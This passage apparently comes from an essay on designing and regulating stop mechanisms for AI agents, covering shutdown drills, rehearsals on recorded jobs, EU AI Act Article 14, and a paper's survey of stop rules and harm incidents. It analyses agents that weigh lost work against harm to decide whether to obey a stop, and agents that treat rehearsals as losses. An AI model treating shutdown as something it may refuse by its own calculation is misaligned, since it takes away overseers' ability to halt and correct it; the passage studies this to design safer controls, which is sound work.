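Drills do the most damage to credibility when the job is known to be sound, because stopping it prevents no harm. A cautious operator might still hold drills only on such jobs. Short pauses are much safer, and it also helps to release the agent quickly once it has complied.

Rehearsals on recorded jobs, as in ShutdownMod, may avoid the problem because they don't interrupt real work. If an agent valued only real results, it would lose nothing by stopping in a recording, and the rehearsals would not affect its choice on a real job. But if it valued every apparently finished job equally, it would count each rehearsal as a loss, and thousands of rehearsals could outweigh the few real orders it received.

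A perfect trigger would not have this problem, because it stops for every genuine order no matter how many orders are drills. A company that cannot tell whether its agent is a trigger should keep drills short.

### What existing rules require

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general requirement for a stop button. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

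This clause does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules on high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Article 14. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case, so the clause may apply differently to the warehouse robot.

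The postponement came partly because the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance were delayed. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of these standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The clause requires that a stop be possible and safe. An enforced halt that leaves the records intact could meet both conditions. *The Law of Stop* points out that such requirements rarely specify who may stop a system, when they may stop it, what counts as a safe state or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. The published criterion and the two signatures in the migration procedure would specify who may stop the system and when.

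An emergency stop on an industrial machine needs neither a stated reason nor a record of honest use, because the machine has no beliefs about why someone pressed the button. But stopping a machine abruptly can be dangerous, as it can with an AI agent. *The Law of Stop* distinguishes the simple stop of an escalator from the sequenced shutdown of a process plant and the networked stop of a railway. An agent that controls several services may need to stop them in order, as a plant does.

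The paper also examines 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

It also analyses 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm and finds no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was usually the technical means for agentic systems and legal authority for economic and informational harms. Two language models coded the incidents, so the exact shares are uncertain. The result still suggests that a company without an enforced halt should build one before refining its requests.

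The paper proposes a duty to keep an agentic system stoppable at every point where someone could halt it. It also proposes emergency authority to order a stop in the infrastructure the system runs on, and would give supervising authorities and independent evaluators access to the evidence that justifies a stop. That evidence resembles the logged reason in the migration procedure, but it would go to people who decide on or review a stop. An agent that decides for itself whether to comply needs some of it too.

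Stating the conditions for resuming work could make the agent more likely to obey a stop request. Anthropic restored access to its models in stages, after training a filter that blocked the bypass the government had cited. The migration procedure could likewise include a promise to resume the job once fewer than 1% of records fail the test. If the agent would lose 4 hours of work by pausing, rather than 10 by abandoning the job, its threshold falls to 4 hours. It would then obey the careless operator, whose orders imply 4.8 hours of harm.
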